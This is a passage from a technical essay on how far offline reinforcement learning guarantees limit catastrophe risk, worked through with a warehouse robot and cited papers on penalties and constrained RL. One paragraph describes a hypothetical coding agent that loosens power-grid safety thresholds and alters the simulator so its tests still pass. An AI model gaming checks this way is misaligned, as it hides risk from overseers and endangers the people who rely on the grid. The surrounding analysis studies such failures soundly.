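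The values of ε in such theorems look small for the same reason. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove error bounds that hardly depend on the number of steps when the rules of the environment stay the same throughout the episode. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) lets the rules change from step to step, and its bound grows with √H. Both papers measure ε on a scale where the maximum total reward is 1, so a gap of 0.05 is as large as a gap of 5 in an episode of 100 steps with rewards of up to 1 each.

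### Discounting

With a discount factor γ, a catastrophe at step t costs γ^t · L, counting steps from 0. If P_t is the probability that it happens at step t, the guarantee gives

Σₜ γ^t · L · P_t ≤ ε.

The later a catastrophe happens, the less of the permitted gap in expected return it uses up. Take γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and L = 100. The bound on the probability of a catastrophe at the start is 0.01/100 = 0.01%. By step 500, the loss has shrunk to 0.66 and the bound has risen to about 1.5%. From step 917 onwards, the bound exceeds 100%. A robot that is certain to hit someone at step 1,000 loses only 0.0043 in expected return, which is less than half of the permitted gap.

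The same figures apply if the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a disaster ends all further reward. The most a robot can collect from step t onwards is γ^t/(1 − γ), which is again 100 · 0.99^t.

Some analyses ignore late events altogether. Jiang and Xie note that one can cut off an infinitely long episode after some multiple of 1/(1 − γ) steps, because omitting the later rewards causes only a small error in the expected return. However, a catastrophe after the cut-off then has L = 0.

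A discount factor is often used only to help the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues report that nearly all the driving papers they examined discounted future rewards during learning, although the undiscounted total is generally the right objective for a trip that ends. A gap in discounted return is not the same as a gap in the undiscounted total.

The reward formula itself can also make a penalty depend on timing. The driving planner in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates possible futures and subtracts D/n for a collision n steps ahead, where D is a constant, because predicted collisions further ahead are less likely to happen. For a bound that covers all collisions, L would be the smallest penalty, which applies at the greatest depth the planner searches.

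### Probability and expected harm

Even when L is right, a bound on probability is not a bound on harm. Call L the registered loss, and let M be the true harm of a catastrophe in the same units. The guarantee limits the expected registered loss, L · p, to ε. The expected true harm is M · p, so the limit on that is

ε · M/L.

Suppose a unit of the robot's reward is worth $1 to the warehouse and injuring a person does $10 million of harm. The collision probability is still at most 0.5%, but the expected harm can be as high as $50,000 per episode, for deliveries worth about $8. To limit the expected harm to $1, the collision probability must be at most one in ten million, which requires a gap of 0.00001 when L = 100. Raising the penalty to ten million would make L equal M, but it would also widen the range of returns, which would change the ε that the data can support.

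A fixed penalty also hides differences in severity. If every collision subtracts 100 from the robot's reward, a policy that bruises someone in 0.5% of episodes has the same expected return as one that kills someone in 0.5% of episodes, provided their task returns are equal. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) address this with a separate cost that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, and they train the car to keep the total below a threshold. A small gap in the driving reward would not by itself bound that cost.

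### When the reward omits the disaster

If the reward has no term for a catastrophe, and the catastrophe doesn't interrupt any rewarded work, then L = 0 and the simple rule gives no bound. Without the collision penalty, the corner-cutting robot of the previous section has an expected return of 8.5, against 8 for the comparator, even though it collides in 1% of episodes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that very capable systems will run into this problem with almost any reward their designers write. In their model, a designer has a true reward function r∗ that gives every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. Because r∗ is too complicated to write down, the agent receives a proxy reward r̂, which may come from code, human ratings or both. The agent knows the exact probability of each outcome under each policy. It chooses the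 policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so its suboptimality gap, measured in the proxy, is zero. Let V̂ be the expected true reward of that policy.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, if a neural network with random weights controls a humanoid robot, the robot falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. V₀ is the highest expected true reward that any uninformed policy achieves. The second is an uninformed reward function, which is just as arbitrary but is pursued by a capable agent that has full knowledge of the environment and may rearrange the world to do so. V̄ is the highest expected true reward obtainable when an agent pursues such a function, and σ̄ is the corresponding standard deviation of the true reward. They expect V̄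 and σ̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. They call performance catastrophic if V̂ falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

Catastrophe in this sense is a low average over possible environments, preferences and outcomes, rather than an event that happens in some fraction of episodes, as the robot's collision does.

The main theorem gives the amount of information about r∗ that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

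I(r∗; r̂) ≥ (1/p_att) · d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true reward. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over environments, and p_att is the largest attainability of any outcome. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins,

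d(a, b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which is large when b is much closer to zero than a.

A simple case from their paper, with numbers added, shows why a gap of zero doesn't help. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0, and only 1% are safe. In any given environment, one outcome in a million is attainable, and an arbitrary policy leads to a safe outcome 90% of the time. The agent takes the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. If the proxy contains no information about safety, that outcome has only a 1% chance of being safe. An arbitrary policy does far better because it isn't competent enough to reach the top of an arbitrary ranking.

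There are a million possible environments, each with its own set of attainable outcomes. To bring the average up to 0.5, the designer has to get the top of the ranking right in about half of them. In this case the bound holds without the σ̄ term, and d(0.5, 0.01) is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward, or about 290 kilobytes. With less, optimising the proxy exactly gives an average score below 0.5, whereas picking a policy blindly gives 0.9.

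Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. If the proxy counts a blackout as one outage, a blackout lowers the proxy reward by the same amount as a routine shutdown.

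#### How far the assumptions carry

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that it is bad to hit someone in one aisle reveals nothing about the next aisle. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by dividing outcomes into groups with the same reward. The result then depends on how often an agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this may be no easier than reaching a particular outcome, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Suppose a group instead contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. The agent can then reach at least one of them in 63% of environments, and the factor 1/p_att falls from a million to about 1.6. For a group as broad as "the goods arrived and nobody was hurt", the theorem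 may require almost no information.

The amount of information required is also uncertain. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the divergence term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. At 2.3 bits each, a billion environments require about 290 megabytes, which is not obviously infeasible. For the term to reach a terabyte with V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be smaller than 2^(−10¹³).

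Another assumption is that the agent optimises the proxy exactly. A theorem in the paper shows that weaker optimisation can help. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation pressure that together beat V₀. The theorem doesn't show how to find that level or how large the improvement is. A pessimistic offline learner is far from an exact optimiser because it avoids poorly recorded actions, but ε doesn't measure how much protection this gives.

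The designer in the model must also choose the proxy in advance, using no knowledge of the environment beyond what r∗ implies. Real designers watch what a system does and change its reward. Marklund and colleagues leave this continual correction to future work, along with systems that stop learning before deployment.

Finally, the result depends on uninformed behaviour being fairly safe. That is plausible for a coding agent, whose random edits would seldom get past review. It is less plausible for a heavy robot driving at random among people, for which V₀ may be low.

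The simple rule still fails despite these limits, because omitting a single disaster is enough to make L zero. For someone checking a reward function, the theorem's more useful lesson is that designers can correct any failure once they have identified it, but a complex environment may have too many to list beforehand. The theorem does not establish that every fixed reward given to a capable system leads to catastrophe.

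### Checks before dividing by L

1. **Get the full specification.** L depends on the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one described all four thoroughly. Follow the reward through the code to the point where the learning algorithm receives it, since a wrapper may clip or rescale it on the way.

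2. **Compute the loss from pairs of episodes.** Write down two episodes that differ only in the catastrophe and its consequences, and subtract one return from the other, in the units of ε. Repeat this for the mildest event that counts as a catastrophe and for the latest step at which it can happen. L is the smallest difference. Include every term that the event changes: a collision may trigger both a collision penalty and a repair cost, for example.

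3. **Compare a catastrophe with doing nothing.** Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine driving rewards they could evaluate gave the crash the higher return. The warehouse robot's reward passes this test, because an otherwise average episode with a collision scores 8 − 100 = −92, and standing still scores 0.

4. **Find the risk at which working is no better than standing still.** For the robot, 8 − 100q = 0 gives q = 8%, so its reward function rates a robot that delivers normally and collides in one episode out of 12 or 13 as no worse than one that never moves. None of the nine driving rewards required safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, and the strictest would have accepted crashes 2,000 times as often. Such a figure doesn't invalidate ε/L, but it does show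 that the registered loss is far below the true harm. (How large a penalty makes the optimal policy safe depends also on what risk-taking earns.)

5. **List the disasters that have no term in the reward.** For each, work out whether it would still reduce the return, perhaps by stopping deliveries. If it would leave the return unchanged or raise it, no value of ε bounds its probability, and any limit has to come from a separate constraint or from direct testing.

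## Checking the comparator and the gain from taking risks

Once L is settled, the simple rule still requires that the comparator never cause a catastrophe and that the learned policy earn no more task return than the comparator. A guarantee on expected return establishes neither condition.

### Comparators that have accidents

If the comparator has accidents, its own catastrophe probability goes on top of the bound. As long as the learned policy earns no more task return than the comparator, the identity derived earlier gives

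p(π̂) ≤ p(π_c) + ε/L.

Suppose people used to drive the warehouse's vehicles and hit someone in 0.3% of episodes. If those drivers are the comparator in the robot's guarantee, a gap of 0.5 and a loss of 100 give a bound of 0.8% instead of 0.5%. More data can shrink the gap ε but not the 0.3%.

A robot can have a higher expected return than its comparator and still be more dangerous. For example, an older generation of slow robots might earn a task return of 6 and collide in 0.1% of episodes, for an expected return of 5.9. The corner-cutting robot earns 8.5 and collides in 1% of episodes, for an expected return of 7.5. It beats the old robots by 1.6 but collides ten times as often. Even the bound with the added 0.1% fails here, because the new robot gains far more return from its extra deliveries than it loses from its extra collisions.

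Research on "safe policy improvement" calls this kind of progress "safe". In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow (2016) call a policy safe if it is guaranteed to perform at least as well as a given baseline. Their method starts from an imperfect model of the environment whose errors have known limits. It looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the baseline in expected return, assuming the least favourable model within those limits. The baseline has an advantage of zero over itself under every model, so the best worst-case advantage is never negative. By this definition, the corner-cutting robot is a safe improvement over the old robots. Readers of offline learning papers should check whether "safe" in a title refers to return or to accidents.

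Risky comparators are hard to avoid in offline learning because the guarantee is only useful if the dataset covers the comparator. The data record what the drivers did, including their habits at blind corners. A policy that never collides might have to stop at every such corner. If the drivers stopped at a given corner in only 1% of the recorded episodes, the coverage ratio for the careful policy is at least 100, compared with 1 for the drivers' own policy. The bounds described earlier grow with the square root of this ratio, so ε would be about ten times larger for the careful policy.

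An accident-free record does not prove that the comparator never has accidents. Drivers who hit someone in 0.3% of episodes have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a collision. Setting p(π_c) to zero therefore requires an argument about how the comparator behaves, for example that it always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see.

### The price of safety

The simple rule can fail even when the comparator is optimal and never collides. Suppose that cutting corners in every episode raises the robot's task return from 8 to 10 and leads to a collision in 4% of episodes. With L = 100, the expected return is 10 − 4 = 6, below the comparator's 8. A robot that cuts corners in a quarter of its episodes has the same averages as the corner-cutting robot above. It collides in 1% of episodes, twice the bound the simple rule gives for its gap of 0.5.

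How far a policy can exceed the simple rule depends on how much task return it can buy with a given amount of risk. Let S̄₀ be the highest expected task return of any catastrophe-free policy. The price of safety is

λ* = the largest value of (S̄(π) − S̄₀)/p(π) over all policies π with p(π) > 0.

If no policy in the warehouse gains more task return per unit of added collision probability than cutting corners does, then λ* = 2/0.04 = 50. A policy can then gain at most 0.5 of task return for each percentage point of collision probability it adds. If taking risks never increases task return, we can set λ* to zero.

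The corrected bound takes two steps. By the definition of λ*, the learned policy's task return is at most S̄₀ + λ* · p(π̂). Subtracting the loss from catastrophes, which is at least L · p(π̂), gives

J(π̂) ≤ S̄₀ − (L − λ*) · p(π̂).

If the comparator is the best catastrophe-free policy, its expected return is S̄₀, and the guarantee puts J(π̂) at S̄₀ − ε or higher. So, provided L is larger than λ*,

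p(π̂) ≤ ε/(L − λ*).

For the robot, this bound is 0.5/(100 − 50) = 1%. The robot that cuts corners in a quarter of its episodes reaches the bound exactly, so no smaller bound can hold given the same information.

A cruder bound uses only the most extra task return any policy could earn over the comparator. The robot's task return never exceeds 10, which is 2 more than the comparator's. Substituting 2 into the identity gives a bound of (0.5 + 2)/100 = 2.5%. The table compares the three calculations for several values of L, with the gap held at 0.5.

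| Loss per collision, L | Expected return when always cutting corners | Simple rule, ε/L | Corrected bound, ε/(L − λ*) | Cruder bound, (ε + 2)/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.4 | 1.25% | none | 6.25% |
| 60 | 7.6 | 0.83% | 5% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 6 | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.33% | 1.25% |
| 1,000 | −30 | 0.05% | 0.053% | 0.25% |

With L = 40, always cutting corners is the optimal policy. A learner that finds it has a gap of zero from the optimum and a collision probability of 4%. Reducing ε does not lower that probability, because the policy has the highest expected return under this reward function. With L = 60, the collision-free policy is optimal again, but a robot that always cuts corners falls only 0.4 short of it, which is within the permitted gap. The simple rule understates that robot's risk almost fivefold. The cruder bound is the better of the two valid bounds here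 because L is so close to λ*. When L is at least ten times λ*, the simple rule is at most about 11% too low.

The corrected bound depends on the largest gain per unit of added collision probability, which need not come from the risk with the largest total gain. Suppose the robot could also roll through aisle crossings without stopping, gaining 0.1 per episode and colliding in an extra 0.05% of episodes. The gain is small, but the ratio is 0.1/0.0005 = 200. Because this exceeds L = 100, the optimal policy would roll through the crossings, and the corrected bound would no longer apply. The cruder bound would rise only slightly, to (0.5 + 2.1)/100 = 2.6%, because a robot that took both risks would have a return of 10.1, 2.1 more than the comparator.

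### Working with an uncertain price

Nobody is likely to know λ* exactly. Overestimating it only loosens the bound, but underestimating it makes the bound invalid. If the warehouse's engineers can show only that λ* is at most 80, they get a bound of 0.5/20 = 2.5%.

The two valid bounds are special cases of a more flexible one. Suppose that, for some numbers a and λ, no policy π earns more than a + λ · p(π) above the comparator's task return. If the comparator never causes a catastrophe and λ is below L, the same two steps give

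p(π̂) ≤ (ε + a)/(L − λ).

Setting a = 0 and λ = λ* gives the corrected bound, and setting a = 2 and λ = 0 gives the cruder one.

This form also suggests how to check a choice of λ. The quantity S̄(π) − λ · p(π) is the expected return that π would have if the collision penalty were λ. An engineer with an accurate simulator can therefore lower the penalty to λ and look for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve. If an exact solver proves that no policy exceeds 8.1 with a penalty of 60, then a = 0.1, and the bound for the real penalty of 100 is (0.5 + 0.1)/(100 − 60) = 1.5%. An ordinary training run cannot prove such a limit, because it may miss a better policy, but it can show that λ is too low. If it finds a policy that gains 1 in task return for one extra percentage point of collision probability, then λ* is at least 100.

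Knowing the price also changes how to treat a comparator that has accidents. For any comparator, the argument above gives

p(π̂) ≤ (ε + S̄₀ − J(π_c))/(L − λ*).

The comparator's accidents affect the bound only by lowering its expected return. Suppose the human drivers earn a task return of 8 and collide in 0.3% of episodes, so their expected return is 7.7. Suppose also that the logs record their driving well enough that the gap relative to them is 0.05 rather than 0.5. The bound is then (0.05 + 0.3)/50 = 0.7%, compared with 1% for the collision-free comparator and its larger gap. A comparator with occasional accidents can therefore give a lower bound than a collision-free one if the logs record its driving better.

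In some environments every policy carries some risk. The natural reference is then the safest policy, with the highest task return among equally safe ones. If its catastrophe probability is p₀ and λ* measures extra task return per unit of probability above p₀, a gap of ε relative to this policy gives

p(π̂) ≤ p₀ + ε/(L − λ*).

In the warehouse where people step out from behind a shelf, with p₀ = 0.2% and the same penalty of 50, the bound on the robot's probability of catastrophe would be 1.2%.

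### The same bound in constrained reinforcement learning

Researchers studying constrained Markov decision processes derived this bound for another purpose. In such a process, a policy must maximize reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity within a limit. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls the second quantity utility and requires its expected total to be at least b. The robot fits this form if the reward is its task return, the utility is 1 for an episode without a collision and 0 otherwise, and b = 1. A policy's expected utility then falls short of b by its collision probability.

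The standard way to solve such problems is to add the constraint to the objective, weighted by a number called a Lagrange multiplier. Its optimal value, Y*, bounds how fast the best reward can rise as the limit is relaxed. For τ up to 4%, the robot's best task return with a collision probability of at most τ is 8 + 50τ, so Y* can be set to 50.

In the notation used here, the lemma of Ding and colleagues applies to a policy whose shortfall in task return, plus L times its violation of the limit, is at most ε. If L is at least 2Y*, the violation is at most 2ε/L. Their proof first obtains the tighter bound ε/(L − Y*), which is the corrected bound. Both give 1% at L = 100, but at L = 200 the lemma gives 0.5% and the tighter bound gives 0.33%.

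The proof considers how the best achievable reward changes with the limit. Strong duality means that the multiplier version of the problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. It implies that relaxing the limit by x raises the best reward by at most x · Y*. A policy that violates the original limit by x can therefore earn at most x · Y* more than the constrained optimum, while the penalty subtracts x · L. Its net loss is at least x · (L − Y*) and cannot exceed ε. Ding and colleagues need the lemma because the analysis of their learning algorithm bounds only the sum of the reward shortfall and the penalised violation. The lemma turns this into a bound on the violation alone.

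They assume Slater's condition to obtain strong duality, which means that some policy must have a probability of catastrophe strictly below the limit. A limit of zero can never meet this condition, since no policy has a negative probability of catastrophe. The condition holds for a limit of, say, 1%, and the multiplier Y* is then at most the difference in reward between the constrained optimum and the policy strictly below the limit, divided by that policy's margin below the limit. The robot's best task return at a 1% collision risk is 8.5, and its collision-free policy earns 8 with a margin of 0.01, so Y* is at most (8.5 − 8)/0.01 = 50.

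*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, April 2026) removes the difficulty with a limit of zero. The paper studies agents that explore an environment as evenly as possible while respecting a constraint. An appendix proves that if the penalty weight β exceeds the optimal multiplier ν*, and a policy is within ε of the optimum in the penalised objective, its expected violation is at most ε/(β − ν*). This is again the corrected bound, with β for L and ν* for λ*. The proof assumes strong duality, which is weaker than Slater's condition and allows limits that no policy can stay strictly below, such as zero. The paper notes that for linear constraints it is enough that some policy satisfies the limit. A limit on the probability of catastrophe is linear in how often a policy visits each state and action, so a limit of zero requires only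 that one catastrophe-free policy exists.

The shape of the penalty also matters. Wolf and colleagues' main algorithm penalises the square of the violation, because a smooth objective suits their gradient method. A squared penalty is very weak against small violations. If the robot's objective were 8 + 50p − βp², the collision probability that maximises it would be 25/β, and reducing that probability to 0.1% would take β = 25,000. An ordinary penalty of L per collision lowers the expected return in proportion to p, so once L exceeds 50, any chance of a collision lowers the objective.

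### Why a finite price exists

In a problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, λ* is finite whenever some policy avoids catastrophe entirely. To see this, suppose the state records whether a catastrophe has already happened. Then p(π), like S̄(π), depends linearly on how often the policy visits each state and action. Wolf and colleagues use the fact that the visit frequencies of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and that the corners correspond to deterministic policies.

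Every policy's task return and catastrophe probability are therefore weighted averages of those of deterministic policies. Among the deterministic policies that risk a catastrophe, one has the best exchange rate, which is a ratio of two finite numbers with a positive denominator. The deterministic policies without risk have a task return of at most S̄₀. Mixing these policies cannot improve on the best rate, so λ* equals that rate, or zero if taking risks never raises the task return above S̄₀.

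The argument also gives an upper limit on λ*, which is the largest possible gain in task return divided by the smallest non-zero catastrophe probability of any deterministic policy. This limit can be far too large to use. If some policy can gain 2 and causes a catastrophe with a probability of only one in a billion, the limit is two billion, and λ* itself may be just as high.

When choices are continuous, the return gained per unit of risk can be unbounded. Suppose the robot can pick any speed, and a speed that earns x more task return causes collisions with probability x². The ratio of extra return to collision probability is x/x² = 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks, so no finite penalty removes the risk altogether. With a collision penalty of L = 100, the optimal speed has x = 0.005 and a collision probability of 0.0025%.

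A useful bound can still exist when the gain per unit of catastrophe probability has no upper limit. Since x is never more than 0.025 + 10x², the flexible bound applies with a = 0.025 and λ = 10. For a gap of 0.5 it gives 0.525/90, or about 0.58%, only slightly above the simple rule's 0.5%. The important quantity in such a case is how much a policy can gain from risks large enough to worry about.

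### Penalties large enough to make the optimal policy safe

Several papers address how large a penalty must be for an optimal policy to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives an answer for environments without randomness. An engineer lists the unsafe states, such as a car touching a pedestrian. Other states are irrecoverable, such as when the car has not hit anyone yet but is too close and moving too fast to stop. The key assumption is that every irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within H* steps, whatever the agent does.

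In their construction, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and loses c at every step. Other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and future rewards are discounted by γ. The optimal policy always takes safe actions if

c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

The proof compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can collect at most r_max for H* steps and then loses c per step forever, for a total of

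[ r_max · (1 − γ^H*) − c · γ^H* ]/(1 − γ).

After a safe action, it can stay safe forever and collect at least r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring this second total to be larger than the first and solving for c gives the threshold.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.11 per step if disaster follows within 10 steps, 1.7 if within 100, and 151 if within 500. The threshold grows this way because of discounting.

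Without randomness, each action is either safe or certain to end badly, so the threshold is the gain from a risk divided by 1 and doesn't depend on any probability of disaster. If cutting corners gained the robot 2 and made a collision certain, the threshold would be 2, and a penalty of 100 would be ample. In the real warehouse, the same gain comes with only a 4% chance of a collision, which raises the threshold to 50. A penalty that seems large compared with the rewards can therefore be too small when accidents depend on chance.

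In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments. They want a penalty large enough that the agent prefers every action whose lowest achievable risk of disaster is below some level p to every action whose risk is p or more. The condition they derive cannot hold for any non-negative penalty if r_max is zero or higher. To solve it for the penalty, they divide by qγ^H − p, where q is the least probability of disaster within H steps after an action whose risk is p or more. But q is at most p, so this number is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. Correcting the algebra would not remove the difficulty, because two actions with risks just below and just above p are almost equally dangerous, so a small difference in reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. A price of safety avoids this problem because it compares extra reward with extra risk instead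 of separating actions at a fixed level of risk.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) conclude more generally that, under their conditions, some finite penalty for failure always makes the optimal controller safe, and any larger penalty works too. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

For random environments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose a formula, which they call the Minmax penalty. In their setting, an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and a safe policy is one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. The formula uses two properties of the environment:

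- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it.
- The controllability κ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. κ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. (Pairs that are equally safe from every state have to be left out, or two equally safe routes would make κ zero.)

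If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the optimal policy is safe whenever the penalty for entering an unsafe state exceeds both (R_max − R_min) · D/κ and any ordinary penalty. The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal policy were less safe than some other policy, then starting from the state where the two differ most, its probability of ending safely would be lower by at least κ. The penalty would therefore reduce its expected return, relative to the other policy, by more than (R_max − R_min) · D. The other rewards in an episode cannot make up that much, so the policy would not be optimal.

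This is another form of the upper limit on λ* from the previous subsection, a range of returns divided by the smallest difference in probability. In the four-state chain described earlier, a parameter p sets how random the moves are, and κ = |1 − 2p|. At p = 0, the formula gives the threshold of 2 reported there. At p = 0.45, κ is 0.1, which makes the penalty ten times larger before accounting for any change in the diameter.

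Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but this cannot be true in general. If the safe route is also the shortest, the optimal policy takes it without any special penalty. In their own chain, a smaller penalty that left out the diameter still produced safe optimal policies when p was close to 0.5. The formula is best read as giving a sufficient penalty, which can be much larger than necessary. If always cutting corners were the robot's only risky deterministic policy, dividing the full range of task returns, 10, by 0.04 in a similar way would give a penalty of 250, five times the penalty actually needed.

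### Estimating the penalty during training

Because D and κ are hard to compute, Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate a penalty while it learns. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has assigned to any state and uses the difference as the penalty for entering an unsafe state. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present the same rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and note that it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

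The rule leaves out the division by κ. If the robot's estimated state values ranged from 0 to 10, its penalty would be 10, and cutting corners in every episode would earn 10 − 0.4 = 9.6, more than the collision-free policy's 8. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow in random environments, because each accident lowers the agent's value estimates and widens their range. But their theorem covers the exact formula and doesn't show that the estimated penalty ever becomes large enough.

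They tested the rule in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The goal is worth 1, each step costs 0.1, and in the main test a random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They compared penalties from 0 to 5, averaging over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Small penalties led to policies that often ended in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The penalty that the agent estimated balanced safety and learning speed well. When they made the grid more random, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. It still fell in more often, because it started right beside the lava and no penalty can push the risk below that of the safest policy.

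In a harder simulation, a robot had to cross an area full of hazards, and any collision ended the episode. With the estimated penalty, the robot failed much less often than with three standard algorithms, but it also earned lower returns. Two of the standard algorithms were designed to respect a cost limit, which the experimenters had set to zero, and they still failed fairly often.

### Policies that are only nearly optimal

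The thresholds of Thomas and colleagues, Massiani and colleagues, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues all apply to exactly optimal policies, but a learned policy with a gap of ε is only nearly optimal. The collision probabilities of the two can differ most just above the threshold. With L = 51, the robot's optimal policy never collides. A robot that always cuts corners collides in 4% of episodes, yet its expected return is 10 − 2.04 = 7.96, within 0.04 of the optimum.

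Thomas and colleagues extend their result to an agent that doesn't know the environment's rules. The agent's model gives a set of possible next states for each action, and this set must always contain the true next state. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set, which is another form of pessimism. If the highest of these values is at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with that value is safe. This allows for errors in the model, but the agent must still solve the pessimistic problem exactly.

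The theory takes the worst case over models, but they found this too cautious, so their practical algorithm averages over several learned models. In simulations of hopping, running and walking robots, it had far fewer safety violations than several existing methods, though it still had some. Raising the penalty reduced the violations further but slowed the growth of the reward.

Wolf and colleagues saw a similar drawback with their squared penalty. In a grid with holes to avoid, training took about 2,200 epochs with a weight of 0.005 and about 10,000 with a weight of 100. Violations fell steadily as the weight rose. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the constraint, further increases mainly slowed training and hardly changed how well the final policy explored.

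For a nearly optimal policy, the margin between L and λ* determines the bound. Solving the corrected bound for L gives the loss needed to keep the catastrophe probability at or below a target p:

L ≥ λ* + ε/p.

With a gap of 0.5, the collision penalty has to be at least 50 + 500 = 550 to bring the robot's collision probability down to 0.1%. This assumes the gap stays at 0.5 when the penalty rises, which may require more data.

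## Averages over start states, changed conditions and repeated episodes

Even when all three conditions of the simple rule hold, the 0.5% it gives for the warehouse robot is an average over all the ways an episode can begin, so disaster could still be certain from a rare starting situation. The figure also changes when the robot moves to another building, and it understates the risk of running the robot many times.

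### Rare start states

Suppose one episode in 1,000 starts with a person standing in the aisle, and the robot drives into that person every time. In all other episodes it does as well as the comparator. Its expected return is 0.001 · 100 = 0.1 below the comparator's, well within the permitted gap of 0.5. The simple rule also holds, because the robot collides in only 0.1% of episodes overall, even though it collides in every episode that starts with a person in the aisle.

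To see what the guarantee implies for a single start state, write μ(x) for the probability that an episode begins in state x, and p(x) for the probability of a collision in an episode that begins there. The overall collision probability is the sum of μ(x) · p(x) over all start states. No term in this sum is negative, so each is at most the total, which the simple rule puts at ε/L or less. Hence

p(x) ≤ ε/(μ(x) · L).

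For the person in the aisle, this gives 0.5/(0.001 · 100) = 5, or 500%, which is uninformative. The bound drops below 100% only for start states that occur in more than ε/L of episodes, here one in 200. For a start state that occurs in a tenth of episodes, the bound is 5%. To bound collisions at 10% of the episodes that start with a person in the aisle, the gap would have to be 0.01, fifty times smaller.

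The guarantee limits how many episodes can begin in a state where the robot performs badly. Let g(x) be the comparator's expected return from start state x minus the learned policy's. If the comparator is optimal, g(x) is never negative, because a policy that sees the state can do as well as possible from every start state at once. The average of g(x) is at most ε, so by Markov's inequality at most a share ε/t of episodes begin in a state with a gap above t. With t = 10, that share is 5%, though the bound doesn't identify which start states these are. In the other 95% of episodes the gap is at most 10, so the collision probability is at most 10%, provided the simple rule's conditions hold from each of those start states.

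Even this can fail when the comparator isn't optimal, because gains from common start states can offset losses from rare ones. If a robot's return is 1 higher than the comparator's in 99% of episodes and 100 lower in the other 1%, the average gap is only 0.01.

### A different mix of start states

Now move the robot to a new site, where episodes begin in state x with probability ν(x). If no start state is more than w times as common as before, then

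Σ ν(x) · p(x) ≤ w · Σ μ(x) · p(x),

so the collision probability grows at most w-fold. At a site where 1 episode in 20 starts with a person in the aisle, w is 0.05/0.001 = 50, and the robot's collision probability rises from 0.1% to 5%. It reaches the w-fold limit because all its collisions come from the start state that became more common. If its task return stays at 8, its expected return falls from 7.9 to 3. Someone who knew only the original guarantee, with its limit of 0.5%, could promise the new site no better than 25%.

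The gap to an optimal policy carries over in the same way. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) uses this step to turn a guarantee under one start-state distribution into a guarantee under another, multiplied by the largest ratio between the two distributions. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses one start-state distribution for training and another for measuring the gap. Its "distribution mismatch coefficient" is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often a policy visits a state when starting from the second distribution to how often training starts in that state.

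*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that such a ratio is finite only if the training distribution includes every state that occurs under the other distribution. If a forklift never parked across the aisle at the first site but does at the second, w is infinite. Starting training from all states equally often keeps the ratio finite, but it can still be as large as the number of states.

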